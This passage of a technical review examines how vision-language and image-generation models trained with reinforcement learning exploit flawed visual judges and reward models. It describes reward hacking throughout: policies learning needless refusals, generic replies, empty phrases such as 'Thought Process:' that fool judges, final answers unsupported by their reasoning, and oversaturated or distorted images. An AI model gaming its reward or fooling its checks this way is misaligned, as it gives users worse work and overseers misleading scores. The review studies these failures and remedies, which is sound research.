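The method is also difficult to apply to ordinary photographs. Reviewers found all 100 sampled edits valid on ChartQA and HallusionBench, but only 70% valid on GQA, a dataset of everyday scenes, even after seven rounds of repairs. Some recoloured objects looked unchanged, and some scenes contained a second object of the same kind. Khanbayov and Kurban had required 95% of edits to be valid, so they left GQA out.

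### What an auditor should report

An auditor should report both VGS and GEDR for each dataset, with the number of items and the uncertainty of both. The auditor should also report the re-encoding rate and the same judge's detection rate without the image, since the theoretical limit of one half holds only if the wording contains no clues to the error. In an early version of the map questions, judges without the image detected nearly every error because the false capital was usually missing from the multiple-choice options. If VGS is low and GEDR is clearly above the text-only rate, the auditor can say that the verdicts did not follow these edits, but not that the judge ignores images. A low GEDR doesn't prove that either, because a judge may use the image but misread it.

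Accuracy needs to be reported separately, because a judge that reads every image perfectly and always gives the opposite verdict would have a VGS of 1, since every truth-changing edit would change its verdict. A judge that uses the image can also still choose badly among several traces. On ChartQA images, VisualPRM-8B picked a visually wrong trace as the best 42% of the time, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although VisualPRM-8B scores far higher on both VGS and GEDR.

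Stable verdicts can mislead in the same way. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to pair successful runs in a small grid world with failed runs that have the same actions but a different outcome. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdicts whether it saw the frames separately or combined in one picture, but it accepted only 6% of the successful runs. With combined frames, Qwen3-32B accepted every successful run but did not distinguish any of them from its failed counterpart. These percentages are rough, since they suggest only about 18 pairs per judge. Still, GPT-5.4 would look excellent if measured only on stability, and Qwen3-32B if measured only on accepting successful runs. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting correctness together with stability and sensitivity to real changes in the outcome.

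## What happens when a model is trained against an unreliable visual reward?

An audit tests a judge on a fixed set of attempts. In training, the attempts change in response to the judge's verdicts, so an error that was rare in the audit can spread to most of what the policy writes. The risk depends more on whether the policy can trigger the error than on how often the judge errs.

### Random errors and errors that a policy can trigger

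Suppose the policy gets 30% of its attempts right. The judge accepts 90% of right attempts and 20% of wrong ones, and chance alone decides which ones it misjudges. The mean reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the standard deviation is √(0.41 × 0.59) = 0.492. With GRPO and a large group, the average advantages are

$$\text{right: } \frac{0.90-0.41}{0.492} = +1.00 \qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{0.20-0.41}{0.492} = -0.43$$

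The policy still learns in the right direction, but the judge's errors slow it down. A perfect judge would give right answers +1.53 and wrong answers −0.65, a gap of 2.18, and the errors narrow that gap to 1.42. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the general rule that the direction of learning depends on $J$, the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. In this example, $J$ is 0.7. The policy improves if $J$ is positive, drifts if it is zero, and learns to give wrong answers if it is negative.

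Suppose the judge always accepts one rare kind of wrong attempt, perhaps one that ends with "I have checked this against the image". Each of these attempts gets (1 − 0.41)/0.492 = +1.20, so training favours them over correct ones. If they make up one attempt in a thousand, they barely change the judge's false positive rate, and $J$ stays at about 0.7.

The incentive to use the trick remains even if the policy improves. If all its other attempts were correct, the mean reward would be 0.9 and correct attempts would have an average advantage of 0, but the trick would still get (1 − 0.9)/0.3 = +0.33. Once every attempt uses the trick, all rewards are 1 and all advantages are 0, so nothing moves the policy away from the trick.

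A reward error does no harm until the policy produces an attempt that exploits it. If one attempt in 10,000 does, a run with 512 attempts per step will produce one about once every 20 steps.

Experiments with text models are mostly consistent with this. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors to the rewards for a coding task. The best score during training was 0.892 when the verifier's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates were both 5%, and 0.869 when both were 30%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and also found that random errors mostly slow learning. However, random errors can lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed, and one Llama model collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although $J$ was still 0.4.

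*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted systematic errors instead, so that the verifier always misjudged outputs with a certain property. According to Gupta and Joshi, wrongly rewarding the word "python" cut the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%, while wrongly rewarding the opening word "Certainly" left the share stuck at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, possibly because, as in our worked case, such a trigger would get (0.5 − 0.41)/0.492 = +0.18, far less than a correct attempt.

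A policy can find such errors even when developers haven't planted them. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted as an answer. But a policy doesn't always exploit a systematic error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models against weak software tests that accepted some faulty programs, and the share of reward going to faulty programs did not grow. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in judges to study when policies find them. According to the survey, policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two.

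A visual judge's errors are probably systematic for the most part, since judges tend to repeat the same mistake when they see the same pair again. When the policy answers questions about given images, it can't change the pictures, but it controls every word of its answer. A judge that misreads dark photographs will err on those photographs only. A judge that accepts more wrong answers when they come with a plausible explanation, as many do, has a weakness that the policy can use on every image. (A policy that generates images controls the pixels too, which gives it more to exploit.)

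### Three rewards for questions about images

The most direct evidence on visual rewards comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, at four sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each task pairs an image with a question that the model should answer if it is harmless and refuse if it is risky. The models first learned from example responses and then trained with GRPO on 649 questions, using one of three rewards:

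- The outcome-only reward searches the response for refusal phrases and compares the result with a stored risk label. For a risky question, refusing earns +3 and answering earns −3. For a harmless one, answering earns +1.5 and refusing earns −1.5.
- The answer-aware reward scales this part down and adds $3\sqrt{c}$ points, where $c$ is the share of a reference response's words that also occur in the policy's response. Matching a quarter of the words earns 1.5 points.
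- The evidence-aware reward also gives a bonus for words from a list of things visible in the image, and it penalizes content words that occur in neither the list nor the reference.

All three are fixed programs, and none uses the image during training. The outcome-only reward is also far weaker than the answer check for the sales chart, because even a useless reply to a harmless question gets the +1.5 if it contains no refusal phrase.

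To find out what the policies had learned, Yao and colleagues used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, as the oracle. It sees the image, the question, the risk label, the reference and the policy's response, and it decides whether the response is a case of reward hacking, such as an unnecessary refusal or a generic reply that ignores the question. The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of responses that the oracle puts in this category. On 320 clearly harmless or clearly risky questions, the rates were:

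| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware, by keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The answer-aware reward lowered the hacking rate at every model size, and larger models hacked less, but neither the reward nor the larger size solved the problem. The oracle also compared each trained model's responses with those from before reinforcement learning. At 32B, the outcome-only reward made 54.9% of responses worse. The answer-aware reward raised the average score slightly but still made 26.4% worse.

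Some of the improvement may arise because the oracle judges each response using the same reference that the answer-aware reward trains the policy to match. The oracle may therefore rate responses higher when they share more words with the reference. However, the fall at 2B is about 55 of the 320 responses, which seems too large for this effect alone to explain.

Yao and colleagues attribute the hacking under the outcome-only reward to unequal penalties for mistakes. A policy that can't tell whether a question is risky does best to refuse once the chance of risk exceeds one third, because a wrong answer to a risky question loses more reward than an unnecessary refusal. This holds for the raw rewards, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so if half of a group refuses, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the two rewards differ by 3 points or 6. On clear questions, the unequal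 penalties may therefore matter less than the fact that the reward doesn't depend on what an answer says.

On ambiguous questions, by contrast, the outcome-only reward gives +2 for refusing and only +0.5 for answering, and GRPO preserves this order. The 2B model's hacking rate was 48.1% when the data included these questions.

### Did training create the failures?

A high hacking rate (RHR) might mean only that the model already behaved badly before reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues therefore define a newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR), which is the hacking rate among only the responses that earn more training reward than the earlier model's response to the same question. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and 30 of its responses are hacks. If 40 of the 100 responses earn more reward than before, and 16 of those 40 are hacks, the RHR is 30% and the NRFR is 40%, so hacking is more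 common among the responses that gained reward than among all responses.

The NRFR exceeded the RHR in several settings, including with the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards at both 2B and 32B. Yao and colleagues conclude that training creates new failures. But the NRFR doesn't account for the quality of the earlier response. If the model refused a harmless question before training and refuses it more briefly afterwards, it can earn more reward because the program penalizes length. The old failure then counts as newly rewarded. The comparison with the earlier model's responses is better evidence that training did damage, since it shows that many responses got worse.

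A separate experiment compared three training algorithms under a deliberately absurd reward. A response earned +5 for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", +1 if it otherwise contained "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 if it did neither. There was also a penalty for length. GRPO had hacking rates of 48% to 53%. RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, had rates of 67% to 68%. DAPO, a relative of GRPO with different clipping, had a rate of 67.2% with the 2B model and 45.5% with the 8B model.

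Dividing by the group's standard deviation might help because it limits the advantage a single high reward can produce. If one of eight attempts contains the sentence and earns 5 while the others earn −1, RLOO gives it an advantage of 5 − (−1) = +6. GRPO gives it +2.65, the same as for any lone success in a group of eight, and would do so even if the sentence earned 500. However, GRPO was also the slowest to raise the training reward, so its apparent resistance may be partly a delay, and a longer run could narrow the difference.

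### Does verifier reliability explain the reversal?

In the table above, adding visual evidence raised the hacking rate at every size. On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a vision-language model that checked whether the image supported the response's claims. With this judge, adding visual evidence lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that the verifier's reliability determines whether visual evidence helps, and say that only the verifier varied.

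The keyword check ran on the safety questions and the model judge ran on the charts, so the task differed as well as the checker. Charts mostly have definite answers, and a policy may gain less from naming random objects in them. The added reward also differed. The keyword version adds up to 0.75 points for listed words and subtracts up to 1.6 for unlisted ones, so a response that says "mug" where the list and the reference both say "cup" loses points for a correct description. The extra hacking could come from filling responses with listed objects, as Yao and colleagues suggest, or from avoiding any word that might be penalized.

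Qwen3-VL-235B supplied the training reward on the charts and also served as the oracle. A policy that learned to exploit this model's errors would therefore get a lower measured hacking rate without reading charts any better. On the safety questions, the oracle was not used in training.

The differences are small too. At 2B, the rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7%, or about seven responses out of 320, which could easily be chance. The rate rose at all four sizes, which makes chance less likely, but all four tests used the same questions and oracle. With ambiguous questions included, the 2B model's rate rose from 30.6% to 36.7%, or about 31 responses out of 512, which is stronger evidence that the keyword version did harm.

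A proper test would run both verifiers on both tasks and score the results with a judge from another developer. Until someone does this, the idea that reliable verification makes visual evidence useful remains plausible but unproven.

### Training on blank and random images

Even a verifier that makes no mistakes may fail to reward looking at the image. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-VL on about 2,100 geometry problems and scored only the final answer. In some runs they replaced every diagram with a blank image, or with a diagram from another problem, but left the questions and stored answers unchanged. They then tested the models on four benchmarks of visual mathematics with the proper images:

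| Training images | 3B model, average score | 7B model, average score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 50.9 |
| Correct | 44.7 | 53.5 |
| Blank | 42.3 | 53.2 |
| Random | 42.5 | 54.2 |

With blank images, the 3B model got half of the normal gain and the 7B model got most of it. With random images, the 7B model did slightly better than with the correct ones, but the 0.7-point difference is probably not meaningful.

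A policy can learn geometry from problems with missing diagrams because the questions contain some of the information and it can sometimes guess the rest. Before training, the 7B model solved 9.7% of the problems without their diagrams. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of these solutions contained sound reasoning from the text, so rewarding them improved the model's reasoning in general. Most of the other attempts were wrong, and the verifier correctly gave them no reward.

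The models still relied on images after training. When the test images were blank, the 7B model trained on correct diagrams fell from 53.5 to 30.7, and the one trained on blank images fell from 53.2 to 31.5. But training with correct diagrams had added little to what the model could already do with a picture.

The experiment used only Qwen models, which can improve even under poor rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a text-only study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why, but one suggestion is that this Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems. The blank-image result may therefore not hold for every model, but it does show that a higher score after training with an answer-only reward is weak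 evidence that the model has learned to see better.

### Right answers that the reasoning doesn't support

An answer-only reward also reinforces faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this compression, because the verifier gives very different behaviours the same score.

In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) measured how rewarding only the final answer affects a model over the course of training. In one of their examples, the reasoning arrives at −11, but the final answer is 10, which is correct and earns the full reward. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an answer-only reward and tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. A model then checked whether the conclusion of the reasoning matched the final answer. What they call reliability-conditioned accuracy is the share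 of all questions where the final answer is correct and passes this check.

Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but reliability-conditioned accuracy, which excludes correct answers with mismatched reasoning, only rose from 47.3% to 47.4%. Correct answers with mismatched reasoning grew from 1.7% to 6.2% of all questions, which accounts for almost the entire gain in accuracy. The mismatch rate among all answers increased from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. Mismatches became more common in both the 7B model and a 3B model, and the 3B model had more of them.

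*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) also found that reasoning often became less faithful during training. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that after ordinary GRPO training, the model's reasoning matched its chosen answer option only 79.7% of the time on a video benchmark.

These consistency checks test only whether a policy's reasoning leads to its answer, which is a much weaker requirement than agreement with the image. A policy that misreads both bars of the sales chart but still arrives at 14 passes the checks.

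### A weak judge and a strong judge on the same task

Text-only research has come closer to the controlled comparison that is missing for images. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same medical and science questions and changed only the judge, which marked each criterion in a rubric as met or not met. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of each.

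Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of newly credited criteria, those for which the policy had just begun to receive credit, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. This is good evidence that judge quality matters, though each setting had only one training run.

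In about a third of the errors, the judge accepted a response that met only one of the rubric's two requirements. A visual judge could fail in the same way by accepting an image of three red cups when the criterion also required the leftmost one to be upside down.

The strong judge did not prevent all hacking, because the policy could exploit the rubric. On medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's response 85.8% of the time. When the panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's response on 78.4% of questions. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that reward a response for including something, and the trained model wrote longer responses with more false claims. The keyword bonus for visual evidence has a similar bias, since it rewards a response for each listed object it mentions, even if the object is irrelevant.

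### Which remedies have support?

The evidence supports using a better verifier where practical. It also gives some support to using gating, held-out judges and early stopping to limit the damage from an imperfect verifier.

Gating means that an attempt must pass a trusted check before a less trusted judge can raise its reward. Jia and colleagues tested a version in which a program first checks the final answer and a judge then ranks only the attempts that passed. If four attempts pass and the judge ranks A best, B and C equal, and D worst, their total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Wrong attempts get 0, however persuasive they are. If all attempts are wrong, the judge has no influence, while an ungated judge would still reinforce whichever wrong attempt it ranked highest.

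Reliability-conditioned accuracy rose to 54.7%, compared with 47.4% for the answer-only reward and 52.3% for a judge that scored every attempt separately. Ordinary accuracy also rose, to 55.9%. The judge without a gate also gave scores instead of ranks, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed. The judge read only text and was instructed not to penalize claims that could plausibly come from the image, so it could make the reasoning more coherent but could not check whether the model had read the image correctly. Yao and colleagues recommend gates for visual evidence but did not test one.

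Gating a reward on a check requires a trustworthy check, which open-ended tasks usually lack. A model can also learn to game a consistency requirement. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* gave credit only when the answer was right and the reasoning supported it. This helped preserve consistency, but training could also collapse onto shortcuts.

A held-out judge scores the policy during training without contributing to its reward. If the training reward rises and the held-out score doesn't, something has gone wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues used models from three developers as held-out judges. For visual tasks, the held-out judge should also use a different vision encoder from the policy's.

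A held-out judge can detect reward hacking but doesn't stop it, and a policy may fool a judge it never trained against. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which policies trained against reasoning judges also learned to fool the separate judge the researchers used as their gold standard.

Stopping early can preserve gains that later training would reverse. In the study by Jia and colleagues, reliability-conditioned accuracy under the answer-only reward peaked at 51.2% between steps 20 and 30 and ended at 47.4%. With the weak medical judge, the score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its gain. The training reward kept rising until the end or close to it, so the decline could not be detected from the reward alone.

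Developers therefore need another way to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and compute how likely the same policy would be to write those responses without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising within about 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. Nobody appears to have tested this on images, and a policy that misreads a picture would probably misread it with or without the rubric.

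Gupta and Joshi report that, in the experiments with planted errors, using an oracle every tenth training step turned a plateau in learning into a delay, but preventing collapse took an oracle every second step. Repairing the judge can also help. In one study, training a judge to reject the empty phrases that had fooled it prevented all eight of the collapses seen with the original judge. However, a new search still found phrases that the repaired judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

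## How are generated images and videos scored?

The kind of score determines which faults in a generated image go unpenalized. Three images for the prompt "three identical red cups to the left of a blue bowl, all in one row" help to compare the scores. One is correct, another has the bowl between the second and third cups, and the last has the right layout but one cup's handle melts into the table.

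### Counting and locating with a detector

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names it, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, use a detector trained on COCO photographs to check whether images match short prompts. For the cups, their method would work like this:

1. Count the cups that the detector reports with a confidence of at least 0.9. The usual threshold is 0.3, but at that level the detector tends to report too many objects of the same kind.
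2. Cut out each object, replace its background with grey, and have CLIP, a model that compares images with text, choose the best-fitting colour name.
3. Compare the centres of the boxes. A cup is to the left of the bowl only if the centres are far enough apart for the size of the boxes.

An image scores 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. The picture with the misplaced bowl fails the position check, but the one with the melted handle probably passes because the detector only has to recognize a cup. Nothing checks that the cups are identical or stand in one row, so a developer would have to add rules for both. GenEval's own prompts are simpler and never combine a number with a position.

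The detector also makes mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues found that holes in objects can cause errors in the colour check, as the gap inside a cup's handle might. The detector may put overlapping objects of the same kind in one box, and it has more trouble recognizing clip art than photographs. Still, on 1,200 images the method agreed with annotators 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time.

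That was in 2023. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected more than 23,000 new human annotations on images from eight generators. These are some of the results, as the percentage of images that match the prompt, from older to newer generators:

| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5-large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
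| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval underrates the newest generator by 17.7 points and ranks it below Bagel and Qwen-Image, although people ranked it first. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. GenEval's detector was trained on photographs that usually show dining tables from above, surrounded by chairs or people. Newer generators draw tables in other ways, and the detector misidentified one of Bagel's tables as a bench.

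GenEval's rejections have become less reliable than the totals suggest. People found 6.9% of the Gemini images wrong, but GenEval rejected 24.6%, so even if it caught every wrong image, about 72% of its rejections were mistakes. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for controlling image generators, later used GPT-5.5 to re-examine 227 of its own images that GenEval had rejected, and the model judged 190 of them correct. People didn't do this audit, and it didn't look for wrong images that GenEval had accepted.

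Some developers also use GenEval as a training reward. Its mistakes then become systematic errors, and a policy could get a higher reward by drawing tables as they appear in COCO photographs.

### Asking questions about the picture

A vision-language model can check details for which a detector has no label. In *TIFA* (2023), a language model turns the prompt into questions with expected answers $a_i$, and a vision-language model answers them from the image. The score is the share of its answers $\hat a_i$ that match:

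$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = a_i]$$

For the cups, there might be six questions about the two kinds of object, the number of cups, the two colours and the position. The picture with the misplaced bowl passes five of the six and scores 0.83, which is high for a wrong picture. The language model may also leave out part of a long prompt.

*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) introduced VQAScore, which uses a single question about whether the image shows the whole prompt. The score is the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the answer "Yes". It therefore reflects the model's uncertainty but doesn't show which detail is wrong.

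Kamath and colleagues combine the two ideas in Soft-TIFA. They generate one question for each object, attribute, number and relation, and use the probability $p_i$ of the right answer instead of a 0 or 1. They then take the geometric mean, which a single low value pulls down further than the ordinary mean:

$$\text{score} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

Suppose five of the six probabilities are 0.95 and the misplaced bowl lowers the sixth to 0.10. The ordinary mean is 0.81, while the geometric mean is 0.65. A correct picture with 0.95 for all six would score 0.95 under either mean.

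Kamath and colleagues compared these methods by AUROC, the chance that a correct image scores higher than an incorrect one. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the vision-language model, Soft-TIFA reached 94.5%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. These figures measure how well each method ranks images. Soft-TIFA is less accurate at estimating how often a generator succeeds. It gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6 points on prompts where people found only 31.0% of the images fully correct, an overestimate almost as large as GenEval's underestimate for the same generator.

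Question-based scores can drift too. Kamath and colleagues tested VQAScore with three vision-language models released at different times. Each model's scores matched human judgments well on images from generators older than the model, but less well on images from newer ones. Soft-TIFA held up better, possibly because small questions are less sensitive to changes in how images look. The problem could be worse in training, where the policy's images are always newer than the judge and change in response to its scores.

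Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on 400 single yes-or-no checks with the majority answer of five annotators. The model agreed with the majority 83% of the time (kappa 0.66), while the annotators' own agreement was 92%. If the model's errors were independent, it would get all six checks on a cups picture right only about a third of the time (0.83⁶).

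None of these six questions covers the melted handle, so even perfect answers would not reveal it. *DynEval* (2026) presents a scoring model that rates image quality together with the match to the prompt, so it can distinguish two images that both match the prompt but differ in quality.

### Similarity between image and text

CLIP converts an image and a text into lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, that lie close together if the text fits the image. CLIPScore measures their closeness by the cosine of the angle between them:

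$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The calculation takes little compute and needs no reference image, but no step in it counts objects or compares positions. The picture with the misplaced bowl contains red cups and a blue bowl, so it may score about as well as the correct one. The score also has no natural passing mark, so Ghosh and colleagues chose the best threshold for each type of task. This favours CLIPScore, which then agreed with annotators 80% of the time. It did slightly better than GenEval on single objects and colours, but 22 points worse on counting and much worse on position.

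Similarity predicts even less reliably which of two images people prefer. *HPSv3* (2025) reports that a large CLIP model correctly predicted people's choices 65.1% of the time on one set of pairs and 48.6% on a newer set, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Scores learned from human preferences

Reward models for images also learn from pairs, but they differ in who compared the pairs and what instructions those people received, as *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes. PickScore learned from about 500,000 choices by visitors to a public website. ImageReward learned from about 137,000 rankings by expert annotators, who considered fidelity, harmlessness and how well the images matched the prompt. HPSv3, the latest version of the Human Preference Score, learned from about a million pairs, and its annotators followed guidelines on beauty and how well the images matched the prompt.

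The HPSv3 developers tested these models on four sets of human choices. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the image that people preferred:

| Model | ImageReward's test set | PickScore's test set | HPSv2's test set | HPSv3's test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
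| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

HPSv3 has the best results throughout this table, although its developers ran the tests. PickScore and HPSv2 each beat the other on their own test set, by 6.7 and 3.5 points respectively. Part of each lead may come from prompts and generators that resemble those in the model's training data, but the results also suggest that "human preference" means something different in the two datasets.

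For the cups, such a score mixes beauty with correctness. If the picture with the misplaced bowl has the best light, it may get the highest score, and no one can tell why from the score alone.

### What training against these scores does to images

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the open image generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with different rewards: the Human Preference Score (HPS), an object detector called Grounding DINO, a vision-language model fine-tuned to check whether an image matches its prompt, and a combination of HPS and the detector.

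The policy exploited each reward differently. Under HPS, images became vivid and oversaturated and matched the prompt less well. The scores in this run began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Under the detector and the prompt checker, the policy produced simple, less varied and less realistic scenes centred on one object, presumably because such objects are easy to recognize. Under every reward, including the combined one, it drew distorted tennis rackets and duplicated limbs, and in one image it merged a human body with a bear's head.

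To find out why the rewards didn't prevent this, Hong and colleagues tested them on 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair were made from the same prompt, but one was clean and people had marked the other as having such artifacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, little better than guessing, and ImageReward did so in 133. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, so it would probably score the melted handle and the correct cup the same. A widely used predictor of beauty scored the clean image higher in only 84 pairs, so it tended to score the flawed one higher.

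The proposed remedy is ArtifactReward, which prompts Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A program improved the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, though this result may be optimistic if some of those pairs were also used to tune the question.

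Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the trained generators on a separate benchmark. The table shows realism for a 1-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter generator, and two further ratings for the larger one:

| Reward in training | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Match with prompt, 7B | Beauty, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.547 | 0.434 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.416 | 0.653 |
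| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.517 | 0.445 | 0.544 |
| Prompt checker | 0.475 | 0.580 | 0.442 | 0.598 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.570 | 0.478 | 0.676 |
| HPS, Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.577 | 0.647 | 0.478 | 0.588 |

The clearest case of reward hacking is the 7B generator trained on HPS. Its beauty rating rose by 0.10, while its realism and match with the prompt fell. Combining HPS with the detector brought realism slightly above the starting value and gave the best match with the prompt. But the images were still oversaturated and had artifacts, so Hong and colleagues call the benefit partial. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism much further but lowered beauty somewhat.

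For the 1B generator, every reward raised GPT-4o's realism rating, which doesn't fit well with the claim that training made images less realistic. The small generator may have been so poor before training that even a flawed reward helped. Or GPT-4o may miss some artifacts that people notice.

### Why nearly equal scores cause trouble

Wang and colleagues trained a different generator, FLUX.1-dev, with HPSv2 as the reward model. Its images also became oversaturated, and their quality collapsed at around step 160. Training with another reward model, UnifiedReward, made the images unnaturally dark. Since oversaturation appeared in two unrelated generators trained with HPS, the reward model probably caused it.

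They trace the problem partly to the way GRPO treats scores that are almost equal. Suppose four cups pictures are equally good and should score about the same, but the reward model slightly favours saturated colours and gives one of them 0.38:

| Score | Advantage from score | Win rate | Advantage from win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | −0.93 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 0.32 | −0.56 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| 0.33 | −0.19 | 2/3 | +0.45 |
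| 0.38 | +1.67 | 1 | +1.34 |

The mean score is 0.335 and the standard deviation is 0.027. Dividing by 0.027 multiplies every difference by 37, so a lead of a few hundredths becomes an advantage of +1.67. Scores of 0.331, 0.332, 0.333 and 0.338 would give the same advantages, even though they are a tenth as far apart. Trivial differences therefore affect the update as much as large ones, which Wang and colleagues call illusory advantage.

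Their method, Pref-GRPO, replaces the scores with comparisons. A vision-language model receives the prompt and two images and picks the better one. With $G$ images in a group, the reward of image $i$ is its win rate, the share of comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf{1}(x_i\succ x_j)$$

The win rates in the table follow the order of the scores. The saturated picture's advantage falls from +1.67 to +1.34 because a narrow win counts the same as a wide one. This limit on the advantage matters more in larger groups. In a group of eight, a high outlier gets +2.65 if the other seven scores are equal, while the top image gets only +1.53 if the images are ranked by win rate.

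Wang and colleagues argue that win rates solve the problem because they are more spread out than scores, but GRPO also divides win rates by their standard deviation. Four images in a clear order always get the advantages in the last column, however similar the images are. Evenly spaced scores would have given the same advantages without any comparisons. Win rates limit the influence of outliers, but negligible differences between images still produce full-sized updates.

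Comparing images also can't show whether any of them is correct. If all four have the bowl in the wrong place, the best-looking one can still win every comparison and get +1.34.

The results still favour Pref-GRPO. On a 600-prompt benchmark where Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether images match their prompts, the original generator scored 61.3. Training with HPSv2 lowered the score to 58.8. Training with HPSv2 plus CLIP similarity gave 61.8, with UnifiedReward 63.6, and with Pref-GRPO 69.5.

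That last figure reflects two changes, because Pref-GRPO uses both win rates and a different judge, UnifiedReward-Think. To separate them, Wang and colleagues converted ordinary UnifiedReward scores into win rates, as in the table above. The benchmark score rose only from 63.6 to 64.3, so about 88% of Pref-GRPO's gain over UnifiedReward came with the new judge. The 0.7-point difference could be due to chance. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates a standard error of 0.6 to 1.2 points for two other generators on a different benchmark, also with four images per prompt.

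Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe comparing images as the main stabilizing factor, because converting the scores greatly reduced the drift towards dark images. That is plausible, but their evidence is a set of example images, and they don't report a measure of darkness.

They also don't report how often their judge agrees with people. The best judge in Multimodal RewardBench 2 matched human choices on only about 70% of the benchmark's difficult pairs from the same generator. Some random error seems tolerable, since reversing 10% of the verdicts during training lowered the final score only from 69.5 to 67.9. But the number of judge calls implies that the judge sees each pair only once, so nothing would correct a systematic preference for whichever image comes first.

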